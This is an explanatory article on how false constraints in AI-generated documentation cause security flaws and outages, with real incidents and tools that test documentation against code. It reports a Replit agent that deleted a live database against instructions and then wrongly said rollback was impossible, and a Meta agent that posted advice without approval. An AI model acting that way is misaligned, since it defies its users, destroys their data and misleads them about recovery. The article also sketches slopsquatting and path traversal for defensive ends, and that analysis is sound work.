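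The models were more often wrong about the code than about the task. They made faulty claims about 5.5% of the time when describing the requirements, 13.5% when describing the existing code and 14.7% when explaining how a particular method would solve the problem. Most faulty claims misstated how existing code behaves, and relatively few referred to functions or files that don't exist. In one failed run, the existing code handled only the first two e-mail fields in a numbered series, but the model wrote that it already handled all of them and based its later work on that claim.

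To find out whether false claims in an agent's reasoning cause bad repairs, Wang and colleagues examined the 188 runs that had produced an incorrect patch (a proposed code change). They located the defects in each patch by hand and searched the reasoning for a false claim that could explain them. They found at least one such claim for 127 of the patches, about two thirds.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches its decisions, so a false claim in it could match a defect by coincidence. Wang and colleagues therefore replayed the runs and corrected the false claim just before the agent submitted its patch. In 89.0% of cases, the agent then repaired the defect linked to that claim. This is good evidence that the agents could have avoided the defect with the right information, but weaker evidence that the false claim alone caused it, because the correction also draws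 the agent's attention to the faulty part of the patch. Only about 12% of the corrections led to a complete solution, since many patches had other defects and some tests did not cover the corrected behavior.

The number of false claims in a run is a poor predictor of whether it will fail. Of the runs that solved their task, 96.7% contained at least one false claim. Even in the failed runs, Wang and colleagues could link only about one false claim in 26 to a defect. They say most do no harm because the agent often corrects itself later or its patch doesn't depend on the claim.

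Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that `sendBatch` rejects lists of more than 1,000 items. If its task is to change the format of a date, the mistake has no effect, like the outdated code location in cog, which no agent looked for. If the task involves uploading files, the agent may still discover the error by reading the code of `sendBatch` or testing it with a long list. The false claim does harm only if it leads the agent to leave out a check on the list's length and no test uses a list that long. Wang and colleagues found that some false claims left defects that the benchmark's tests missed, so a run that counts as a success can still contain a defect.

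## How can a false constraint cause a security flaw or an outage?

A false constraint becomes dangerous when someone relies on it and leaves out a safeguard or takes a risk that the software doesn't require. The code, configuration and numbers in the examples below are illustrative, except for the rates of invented packages, which researchers measured. The four real incidents that follow the examples are less clear, partly because much of the false advice behind them is unpublished.

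### The check that nobody writes

Suppose a website lets customers download reports. A model has written the docstring for a small function that reads the requested file name:

```python
# Illustration
def requested_file(request):
    """Return the requested file name, already validated."""  # false
    return request.args["file"]

def download(request):
    name = requested_file(request)
    with open("/srv/reports/" + name) as f:
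        return f.read()
```

`requested_file` returns whatever the visitor sent. A programmer writing `download` would normally check that the name doesn't lead outside the reports folder, but the docstring makes that check look redundant. Without it, a visitor can request `../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` moves up one folder, so the program opens `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Linux server. This attack, called path traversal, could also reach a file that contains the website's database password.

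Ordinary tests would pass, because they use reports that exist. Finding the flaw requires trying a hostile file name, and the docstring also makes that seem unnecessary. The programmer, the reviewer and the agent that writes the tests may all read the same sentence, so safeguards that seem independent can fail together.

The statement "The caller has already validated `name`" inside a function is even harder to verify, because it is true only if every caller validates `name`. A model that sees a function without a check may infer that the check happens elsewhere. If the function does contain a check, an agent tidying up the code may rely on the false statement and delete the working check as a duplicate.

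A promise that code is "safe for concurrent use" means that several requests can run it at the same time without interfering with each other. It can remove a different kind of safeguard:

```python
# Illustration
def withdraw(account, amount):
    """Pay out the amount if the balance allows it.
    Safe for concurrent use."""  # false
    balance = read_balance(account)
    if balance >= amount:
        write_balance(account, balance - amount)
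        pay_out(account, amount)
```

Suppose an account contains $100, and two requests to withdraw $100 arrive almost together:

| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Writes $0 and pays out $100 | | $0 |
| 4 | | Writes $0 and pays out $100 | $0 |

The account has paid out $200, and its balance of zero looks normal. A programmer who knew about the problem would put a lock around the call, which makes request B wait until request A has finished. Without the lock, an attacker can send dozens of requests at once. The gap between reading and writing may last only a few milliseconds, and a test that makes one withdrawal at a time never reveals the error.

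### Rights that a program does not need

An invented precondition usually costs little, but access rights are an exception. Suppose a nightly job counts the day's orders, and its generated documentation includes the line "requires administrator rights". The operator sets up the database like this:

```sql
-- Illustration
-- The report job requires administrator rights.  (false)
GRANT ALL PRIVILEGES ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO report_job;

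-- What the job really needs:
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO report_job;
```

The job works either way. The documented precondition implies the real one, so it satisfies the rule for safe documents. But that rule covers only whether the call works, not what else becomes possible when the caller meets the precondition. If someone steals the job's password, the narrow grant lets the thief read the orders, while the broad one lets the thief change or delete rows in every table. The false requirement makes a break-in much more damaging, although it doesn't help the attacker get in.

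A false requirement that gives a program too many rights also tends to go uncorrected, because nothing fails and nobody has a reason to check the setting. With too few rights, the program would fail on its first run and someone would fix it. A false instruction to turn off a protection, such as "this client works only with certificate checks disabled", tends to go unnoticed for the same reason. Those checks confirm that a program is connected to the right server, and the program runs just as well without them until someone impersonates the server.

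### Packages that exist only once an attacker creates them

Documentation also lists the packages, or ready-made pieces of software, that a program needs. Developers download them from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A generated README might include the line "requires `sendbatch-retry-tools`" when nobody has ever published a package of that name. The installation then stops with an error, and the false requirement does little harm.

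An attacker can change this in three steps:

1. Ask popular models a large number of programming questions and collect the package names that don't exist.
2. Register one of these names and upload malicious code under it.
3. Wait until a developer or a coding agent follows the generated instructions.

The installation now succeeds, so no error message exposes the false requirement. The attacker's code runs with the developer's permissions, either during installation or when the program first loads the package, and can copy passwords or alter other files. This attack is called slopsquatting.

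The best-known measurement of invented package names tested models from 2024. Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples, as *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) recounts. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the measurement with five frontier models of 2026 and found that 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions were hallucinated, depending on the model. The best commercial models had about the same rate two years earlier. One plausible reason is that package names, like the birthdays in the argument by Kalai and colleagues, often follow no pattern, so a model has to memorize them or look them up.

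All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. This overlap helps an attacker because registering one shared name can catch users of competing products. If each model invented different names, the attacker would have to guess which ones to register.

At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The attackers didn't necessarily get those names from models, because criminals registered misleading package names long before slopsquatting. The count also doesn't measure how many people installed the malware.

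Deciding whether a package is invented is difficult. The first three versions of the paper compared names with package lists from 2025, which lack anything published later. They also treated the names that Python programs use to load real packages as package names, but the two can differ. For example, a developer installs `scikit-learn` but loads it as `sklearn`. Both mistakes can make a model seem to invent more packages than it does.

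The wording of the request matters at least as much as the model. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer, using 300 prompts. The models invented package names at rates of 0 to 10% on routine programming tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed as bait for slopsquatting. The weaker of the main models still refused 6 of 10 direct baits without any help. A document with an invented requirement may also act as bait, since it presents the false name as fact to an agent that reads it. This is an inference, because the study tested prompts rather than documentation.

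Checking that a package exists no longer works as a defence once an attacker has registered the name. Raj and Sahu therefore combined a PyPI lookup with a classifier that uses ten features of a package's name and registry entry. With both layers, 76% of runs produced code without invented packages.

### Retries and limits

When a program sends a payment request and gets no answer in time, it can't tell whether the payment went through. Trying again is right only if a repeated request has no further effect, a property that programmers call idempotence. "Safe to retry" is a guarantee of idempotence, and a programmer who trusts it may write this:

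```python
# Illustration
# Docstring of charge(): "Charges the card. Safe to retry."  (false)
for attempt in range(3):
    try:
        charge(card, 40)
        break
    except TimeoutError:
        pass
```

If the payment service charges the card on every attempt but always responds too late, the customer pays $120 instead of $40. With a correct description, the programmer would have attached a unique number to the payment so that the service could detect a repeat, or checked the payment's status before trying again.

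A false guarantee of this kind can also bring down a website. Suppose a generated runbook says that if rebuilding the search index takes more than ten minutes, the operator can safely run the command again. In fact, each command starts a new rebuild without stopping the old one. The two rebuilds compete for the same disk, so both take longer. After another ten minutes, the operator follows the runbook and starts a third. Each attempt slows the site further and makes another seem necessary. A coding agent following the same runbook could keep starting rebuilds all night.

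False limits usually end up in configuration files. In this example, ten web servers share one database:

```yaml
# Illustration
# The database accepts up to 500 connections.  (false: 100)
servers: 10
max_connections_per_server: 50
```

On an ordinary day, each server needs about six connections, 60 in total, and the setting works for months. During a sale, each server tries to open 15. The database refuses everything above 100, so a third of the 150 connections fail and customers get error messages. If the operator had known the true limit and allowed ten connections per server, the extra requests would have waited for a free connection, which is slower but usually works. An invented limit that is too low, by contrast, mostly wastes capacity.

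Timeouts can fail in either direction. Suppose a shop's website has 100 workers, each of which handles one request at a time. Every second, 20 requests need product recommendations from another service, which normally replies within half a second. The number of workers that are busy waiting is

busy workers = requests per second × seconds each request waits.

Normally, 20 × 0.5 = 10 workers are waiting at any moment. But according to the generated documentation, replies can take up to 60 seconds, so the developer sets the timeout to 60. Then the recommendation service stops responding. With a two-second timeout, 20 × 2 = 40 workers would be waiting at any moment, and the rest of the shop would keep running. With a 60-second timeout, the shop would need 20 × 60 = 1,200 workers, but it has only 100. All of them are stuck after about five seconds, and customers can't pay, although payment has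 nothing to do with recommendations.

A false guarantee of speed can make requests fail. If the document says the service replies within two seconds but a large report takes eight, a program with a two-second timeout never receives the report. If the program also retries, the service repeats the same work each time without delivering the report.

These examples would all be hard to investigate afterwards. A review of the database failure would probably record that the servers had exceeded the connection limit. Reviewers would find the false comment only if someone asked where the number 500 had come from.

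### Can the change be undone?

Operators take more care with a change that they can't reverse, so a false statement about reversibility affects whether they make a backup:

```sql
-- Illustration
-- Reversible: add the column again to undo.  (false)
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

This command deletes every customer's phone number, and adding the column again only creates an empty column. The opposite mistake, claiming that recoverable data can't be recovered, may lead someone to give up on the data or to start over and overwrite whatever was left.

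That nearly happened in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. By SaaStr's account, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

When Lemkin asked afterwards about recovery, the agent stated the false constraint that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore a database. It added that it had destroyed all the earlier versions. In a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin reported that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ slightly on the method, but they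 agree that the agent's statement was false.

The reason the agent made the statement is less clear. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. That would make it a case of missing context. Replit later gave the agent access to that documentation. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a current help page, lists connected databases among the things a checkpoint saves.

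The Stack, a technology news site, was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that he could have checked Replit's quick-start guide, which already described rollbacks as covering database changes. It also said that he had not published the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Lemkin partly conceded the point about checking, telling Fortune that with more experience "I would have challenged that" and found out that the agent was wrong.

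The false statement didn't cause the deletion, and Lemkin didn't believe it for long. He posted about the deletion on July 18 and about the successful rollback on July 19. The agent had run destructive commands against instructions, and it could reach live data because the app used a single database for development and real use. SaaStr's team had never thought this was possible. They had relied on development and live data being separate, although, as far as anyone has reported, no document or model had guaranteed that.

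### A malfunction explained as a rule

Three months earlier, a support bot had invented a restriction for Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere. Users were being logged out when they switched between computers, and one of them wrote to customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the bot replied in an e-mail signed "Sam", which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

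According to eWeek, the e-mail falsely claimed that Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". This wording became public only through a Reddit post, which has since disappeared. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied on Reddit that "we have no such policy" and that users were free to work on several machines. He later explained that a security update had caused the logouts.

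The bot presented a fault as a rule, as a docstring generated from buggy code can. This is worse for a company than an ordinary wrong answer, because users who believe the program is enforcing a one-device rule have no reason to report a fault. In this case, so many programmers objected to the rule that the company looked into it within days.

The damage was commercial, with no security flaw or outage. Goldman mentions reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, while eWeek writes that some threatened to, and neither gives a number. Cursor apologised, refunded the affected users and began labelling the bot's replies as AI-generated. This case is the clearest of the four because we have the false sentence, an authoritative denial and the real cause.

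### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, false advice from an agent contributed to a security incident at Meta. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze it. The agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which let other employees see company and user data they had no permission to view.

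The exposure lasted "almost two hours" according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), and more than two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled". This is compatible with the reports, since the wrong people could have had access to the data without misusing it.

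The main disagreement is over how much the agent is to blame. The Information describes a rogue agent that acted without approval. Clayton told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a notice identified it as a bot, and that the engineer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. Clayton also argued that a person could have given the same bad advice. The Verge replied that a person might have tested the advice before posting it.

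Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. The agent posted without permission, but the exposure required someone to act on the answer, and a private answer might have led to the same mistake. The person deciding whether to follow the advice was supposed to catch errors, but decided wrongly. That is not very surprising, given how many false guarantees the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues missed. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent had needed no special access, only "a human to trust its output".

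These accounts describe the advice as inaccurate but don't quote it, so they don't show whether the agent hallucinated a constraint. The agent may have written that a setting affects only one team when it affects the whole company, which would be a false guarantee. It may just as well have suggested a wrong command without saying anything false about what the command does.

### Amazon's outages and the outdated wiki

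Amazon's online shop had several outages in March. The largest, on March 5, lasted about six hours and kept shoppers from paying, viewing their accounts or seeing prices. An Amazon spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2026) that the problem "was related to a software code deployment", meaning the release of new or changed code.

A few days later, the *Financial Times* linked AI tools to a series of Amazon outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the newspaper's reporting. An internal document for a meeting about the outages had at first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted this reference before the meeting. The newspaper had seen both versions. Rogelberg (2026), also citing the *Financial Times*, describes the meeting as mandatory and writes that some of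 the outages discussed resulted from AI coding features.

Amazon disputed this in a public statement. It said that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also said that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims.

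The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted, even if no AI wrote any code. The accounts also cover different periods, since the draft document described a pattern over several months and Amazon counted only a few outages within about a week. The deletion doesn't show whether the deleted sentence was true, because an editor might have removed it for being wrong or for being embarrassing.

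But the size of AI's role is still disputed. Roytburg cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shop's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements might be true, because friction need not mean a new approval step.

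Amazon did not say in its statement which incident involved the outdated wiki, although the headline of Roytburg's article links the wiki to the six-hour outage. The company attributed the March 5 outage to a code deployment, which would be consistent with an engineer having followed bad advice or never having asked for any.

Amazon also describes the cause of the wiki incident as "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one engineer's mistake have a wider effect than it should have. This seems to understate the tool's role. By Amazon's own account, the engineer's mistake was to follow false advice, and the missing safeguard then let the mistake spread. The incident required both, just as the path-traversal example requires both a false docstring and a `download` function without its own check.

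It is also unclear whether the false statement the engineer read was a stale one that the tool repeated from the wiki or a hallucination. If it was a hallucination, a more recent wiki might not have prevented the mistake. The word "inferred" could describe both cases, and Amazon published neither the advice nor the wiki page.

### What surveys of AI outages count

Surveys can't fill this gap because their questions are broader. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey by the company Undo of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. In July and August 2026, 81% of them said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

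This figure is a share of organisations, not of outages. A company with one AI-related incident among thousands of releases counts the same as a company with one every week. All 300 respondents worked on critical software in complex systems, where such incidents are probably more common and more noticeable. Undo also sells debugging tools, so it benefits from a high number.

Most importantly for documentation, the survey question covers incidents with any link to AI coding tools, whether or not false documentation played a part. If an agent writes a faulty calculation that makes a shop's prices wrong for an hour, the incident counts even if every comment in the code is true. The Cursor case would probably not count, because a support bot is not a coding tool. Respondents might disagree about whether to count an incident in which an engineer followed bad AI advice but wrote the change by hand.

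Stokel-Walker also reports that 93% of the leaders in the same survey said an AI hallucination had led someone to misdiagnose the root cause of a problem. A false constraint can cause such a mistake. If generated text gives a database's limit as 500 connections when it is really 100, for example, someone who believes the text will look for the fault elsewhere when the database refuses the 101st. But the published figure doesn't separate false constraints from other hallucinations, such as an invented log entry or a wrongly blamed release.

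## Can running the code expose a false constraint?

In the database example, the 101st connection shows that the documented limit of 500 is wrong, but by then customers are getting error messages. A test can show this earlier. A programmer or a language model turns a statement from the documentation into a small program that fails if the statement is false, then runs it against the real code. This can work well for statements about what a function returns or which exceptions it throws. But the tools researchers have built so far either raise many false alarms or miss most of the errors, and tests can't determine whether some constraints are real.

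### From comments about locks to executable contracts

Researchers were turning code comments into automated checks long before language models wrote comments. iComment, the 2007 tool whose developers described the Mozilla cases, extracted rules such as "the caller should grab the lock" from C and C++ comments and searched the code for violations without running it. *@tComment* (Tan, Marinov and colleagues, 2012) turned Java comments about `null` into rules and checked them by running the methods. *Translating code comments to procedure specifications* (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018) describes Jdoctor, which translates Javadoc comments into executable Java expressions. In one example, a short comment yields a precondition (the input must not be `null`), a guarantee (the returned list is not empty) and an exception. Blasi and colleagues report 91% precision for these translations. Ordinary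 test generators try to reach as many lines of code as possible, so they test documented behavior only by coincidence. *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025) instead describes a tool that takes the conditions Jdoctor extracts and searches for inputs that exercise each one.

@tComment shows how hard even a narrow version of the task is. If "not" or "never" appeared within three words of "null" in a parameter's comment, the tool inferred that the method should throw an exception when that parameter was `null`. If "null" appeared without such a word nearby, it inferred that the method should run normally. It then called the methods with random inputs. In seven projects, Tan and colleagues found 29 real inconsistencies between comments and code, along with 39 false alarms.

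@tComment's alarms were right much more often when a comment specified an exception and the code threw none (22 of 30) than when the comment seemed to allow `null` but the code threw an exception (4 of 34). The Gamma comment is an error of the first kind, but @tComment would have missed it because the sentence doesn't mention `null`.

The tool also had to treat "must not be null" as either a duty on the caller or a rule the method enforces. Tan and colleagues chose the second reading because library methods can't rely on callers to pass valid values, and they warn that it may not suit applications whose programmers leave such checks to the caller. A language model that writes tests from documentation has to use one of these readings too, usually without reporting which.

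### Document testing

In document testing, a language model reads a comment and writes tests for whatever the comment states. Kang and colleagues, who introduced the method, built it in four steps:

1. The model receives the comment and the method's signature (its name and parameters) but not its body. It lists the testable statements in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]".
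2. For each statement, the model writes three tests. The prompt now includes the name of the class, the code that creates its objects and some existing tests to imitate.
3. The system runs the tests and ignores any that do not compile.
4. The comment receives a score that rises with the number of passing tests and falls with the number of failing ones.

Kang and colleagues hid the body because a model that sees the code may write tests that agree with the code instead of the comment. For the Gamma comment, a test might look like this:

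```java
// Illustration
@Test
public void nonPositiveShapeThrows() {
    assertThrows(MathException.class,
        () -> Gamma.regularizedGammaP(-1.0, 2.0));
}
```

The method returns NaN, so the test fails. The failure shows a developer which sentence is wrong and an input that proves it. In one case from the experiment, a generated comment said that a method returns `null` for an unknown column of a table. The model wrote a test that asked for the column "UnknownCol", and the method threw an `UnknownKeyException`.

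Kang and colleagues turned to tests after nine existing detectors had failed. They tried these detectors on the 141 comments by GPT-3.5 that they had been able to label without ambiguity:

- Four looked for inconsistencies between code and comments. Two of these were trained models, Deep-JIT and DocChecker. The other two were GPT-3.5 itself, asked for a verdict either directly or after reasoning step by step.
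- Four measured similarity, two of them between the generated comment and the developer's own, and two between the comment and the code.
- One was designed to find incorrect chatbot answers about software libraries.

None of the nine detectors gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. Even the two that could consult the developer's comment failed, probably because similarity to that comment is a poor indicator of accuracy. With only 141 comments, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship between score and accuracy, but a detector that weak would not be much use.

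Tests written from accurate comments passed significantly more often than tests written from inaccurate ones (p = 0.002). Kang and colleagues excluded errors about the developer's intention and references to things that don't exist from the rest of the analysis, since tests can't be expected to find these. On the remaining comments, document testing reached a ROC-AUC of 0.67, which means a randomly chosen accurate comment had a 67% chance of getting a better score than a randomly chosen inaccurate one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

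A score of 0.67 is a modest success. Kang and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 46% of the inaccurate comments and keeps 72% of the correct ones. Suppose a team applies it to 1,000 comments, of which 200 are inaccurate (about the share they found for GPT-4). The threshold removes 92 of the inaccurate comments but also 224 of the 800 correct ones. That leaves 684 comments, 108 of them inaccurate, so the error rate falls only from 20% to 16%.

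Some of the failures were not caused by errors in the comment. One set of tests needed a file that did not exist, so nearly all of them failed although the comment was correct. In another case, the comment said that a method was "no longer supported and may be removed". From this the model hallucinated a constraint that calling the method has no effect, and the test it wrote for that constraint failed.

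### How much does a failed test prove?

Since tests can be wrong, a single failure doesn't prove that the comment is false. Kang and colleagues use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much it should count. Let A mean that the comment is accurate, and let E be the result of a test. Then

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(not A | E) = P(E | not A) × P(not A) / P(E).

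Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E). It also turns the probabilities of A into odds, meaning the probability that the comment is accurate divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after the test = odds before × P(E | A) / P(E | not A).

Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability that it passes if the comment is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). If the tests are independent, then

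odds after = odds before × (p₁/p₂)^passes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))^failures.

For example, suppose tests pass 90% of the time for accurate comments and 60% of the time for inaccurate ones. If four in five comments are accurate, the odds that a given comment is accurate start at 4 to 1. Each pass multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

| Test results | Odds that the comment is accurate | Probability |
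|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 80% |
| One pass, one failure | 4 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Two failures | 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Five passes | 4 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 30 | 97% |
| Five passes, one failure | 4 × 1.5⁵ × 0.25 ≈ 7.6 | 88% |

Taking logarithms turns the formula into the score that Kang and colleagues used, which is the number of passes minus w times the number of failures. With the pass rates above, w is log 4 / log 1.5, or about 3.4, so one failure cancels between three and four passes. (Kang and colleagues print the fraction for w upside down, but this didn't affect their results because they tried a wide range of values.)

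The score worked best when w was above 10, so in practice failures needed even more weight. The last row of the table suggests why. The formula treats every test as evidence about the whole comment, even though one false statement makes a comment inaccurate. Five passing tests of the return value don't show whether the method throws a `MathException`. A reader who wants to know whether a particular constraint is true should therefore look only at the tests of that constraint.

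Tests of the same statement are often wrong together, which creates the opposite problem. If the model misreads a sentence, all three tests may contain the same misreading. The second failure then adds almost no information, and the true probability after two failures is higher than 20%.

### CASCADE: new code as a second opinion

A developer who sees a failing test needs to know whether the test or the documentation is wrong. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, answer this by having the model write the method a second time, from the documentation alone. If the new code passes a test that the old code fails, two separately generated programs agree on what the documentation means, and the old code does something else. CASCADE works as follows:

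1. A model writes tests from the documentation, and the system runs them on the existing code. If the tests do not compile, the model has three attempts to repair them.
2. If the tests still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE stops without raising an alarm.
3. Otherwise, the model receives the class with the body of the method removed and writes a new body that fits the documentation.
4. The system runs the same tests on the new code.
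5. CASCADE raises an alarm only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

The main example is `startsWithAny`, a method from an Apache library that checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. According to its documentation, the method ignores case, but the code doesn't. A developer probably copied the phrase from a similar method. The comparison happens several calls deeper, so someone who reads only this method can't see the mistake.

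| Old code | New code | Example of a test for `startsWithAny` | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" | The documentation and the old code disagree |
| Fails | Fails | "hello world" does not match the list "he", "world", as if it had to start with both | The test is probably wrong |
| Passes | Passes | "hello" starts with "he" | No evidence of a problem |
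| Passes | Fails | "Hello" does not start with "a", but the new code always returns true | The new code is unreliable, so no alarm |

The method should also work for the Gamma comment. A model that implements the false sentence would write code that throws a `MathException` when `a` is negative. The test would pass on that code and fail on the real method.

To measure how well CASCADE works, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 changes in the histories of Java projects and looked for those in which developers had corrected a false statement in the documentation. They ended up with 71 methods that they could still compile and run, each with the documentation before and after the correction. Then they varied the conditions for an alarm:

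| Condition for an alarm | Real errors found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the old code | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| A failing test passes on the new code | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| As above, and no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real errors that the tool finds. The second implementation removed 24 of the 27 false alarms but also lost 24 of the 41 real errors. Kiecker and colleagues accept this loss because developers tend to abandon tools that waste their time. A team checking freshly generated comments might prefer the first row, since deleting a doubtful sentence takes less work than having a maintainer investigate it.

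Most of the missed errors had no test that compiled, or none that tried the input that would have exposed the error. According to Kiecker and colleagues, both false alarms arose because the tests and the new code contained the same wrong assumption about something the documentation did not specify. The tests are not a fully independent check on the code, because the same model wrote both.

### Why rare errors make alarms less reliable

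In the first comparison, half of the documentation items were wrong. Kiecker and colleagues then added correct items until only one in ten was wrong, and CASCADE's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39. The tool still found the same 15 errors, but it raised more false alarms because there were now nine times as many correct items.

In total, CASCADE raised false alarms on 31 of 814 correct items, or 3.8%. Its precision at any error rate follows from

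precision = wrong share × recall / (wrong share × recall + correct share × false-alarm rate).

| Share of documentation that is wrong | Right alarms per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 19 | 85% |
| 10% | 21 | 34 | 38% |
| 2% | 4 | 37 | 10% |

The first two rows differ slightly from the published figures because they apply the overall false-alarm rate to every mixture. The true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of the "false" alarms may be real errors that nobody had noticed. Kiecker and colleagues assumed that most of the added items were correct because developers had left them alone when correcting another comment in the same class.

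They also compared CASCADE with other methods, including the model it was built on, GPT-4.1 mini. They asked this model directly whether the documentation was consistent with the code, or whether it contained an inconsistency, with and without the rest of the class:

| Method | Recall | Precision, half wrong | Precision, one in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Model asked about consistency, with the whole class | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
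| At least three of four answers report an error | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| DocChecker, line by line | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The wording of the question affected the model's answer. It usually said no when asked whether the documentation of `startsWithAny` contained an inconsistency. When asked whether the documentation and code were consistent, it sometimes said they were not, and in one case it correctly guessed why.

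DocChecker reached its high recall by flagging almost everything. When it correctly flagged a faulty comment, it also flagged the corrected version in at least 98% of cases. CASCADE accepted the correction 87% of the time. It is useful to test any detector on corrected text, because one that flags the false sentence and its replacement equally has probably not identified the error.

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably improve both CASCADE and the direct answers. So these results don't show how large the advantage of running the code would be today. They also cover only mistakes that people made, because Kiecker and colleagues excluded generated documentation.

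### What CASCADE found in real projects

Kiecker and colleagues also ran CASCADE on current versions of open-source projects in Java, C# and Rust. For nine of these projects, with about 7,800 documented methods in total, they list 74 alarms, of which 30 (about 41%) were correct. That share is close to the result with one wrong item in ten, although most of this work used an older model and many projects had vague documentation. The researchers considered 17 of the 30 inconsistencies too minor to report. They reported the other 13, and developers have fixed 10 of them.

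In one case, the documentation was correct and the code had a bug. Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, has a method that should return a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum. CASCADE tested minimum values close to the largest number the type can hold, and the method crashed because of a rounding error. Deleting the documented guarantee would have removed the inconsistency without fixing the bug.

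Another alarm exposed an omission in the documentation, which contained no false statements. In RustQuant, a finance library, a function sets a new price and returns the change from the old one, but the documentation didn't specify what the returned number was. CASCADE found the omission only because the tests relied on the model's reasonable guess, which a programmer might also have made, that the number was the new price.

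### Starting from what the code does

*CASCADE* and document testing can miss an error if the model never generates an input that exposes it. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the code instead. EvoSuite, a conventional program, generates inputs that reach as many parts of the code as possible and records each result as a test. A language model then reads the documentation and the test, but not the code, and judges whether the recorded result agrees with the documentation.

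In an example from Lee and colleagues, the method `getPackageName` should extract the package name from a class name. After they planted a bug, EvoSuite recorded that the input "line.separator" returned "ine". The documentation doesn't mention this input, but a reader can work out that the answer should be "line".

METAMON asks the model every question in two opposite forms. For example, one test contains the line "the result equals 'ine'" and the other "the result does not equal 'ine'". A consistent model should accept one and reject the other. The model judges each form five times and may answer "undecidable". METAMON adds up the answers, so contradictory ones cancel out. Combining the two forms mattered a great deal, because scores from the original form alone identified wrong results no better than chance.

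Lee and colleagues tested METAMON on 9,482 pairs of documentation and tests, half of which recorded the effect of a planted bug. With GPT-3.5, it reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48. A stricter threshold raised precision to 0.93 but reduced recall to 0.20. If only one pair in ten had been wrong, precision at the first threshold would have been about 0.22, given the same error rates.

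These figures are not comparable with CASCADE's. Lee and colleagues included a planted bug only if EvoSuite had already produced a test that exposed it, so the model never had to work with tests that missed the bug. Many misjudgements also came from GPT-3.5's weak arithmetic. In one answer, it treated one half as smaller than one third. Current models don't often make that kind of mistake.

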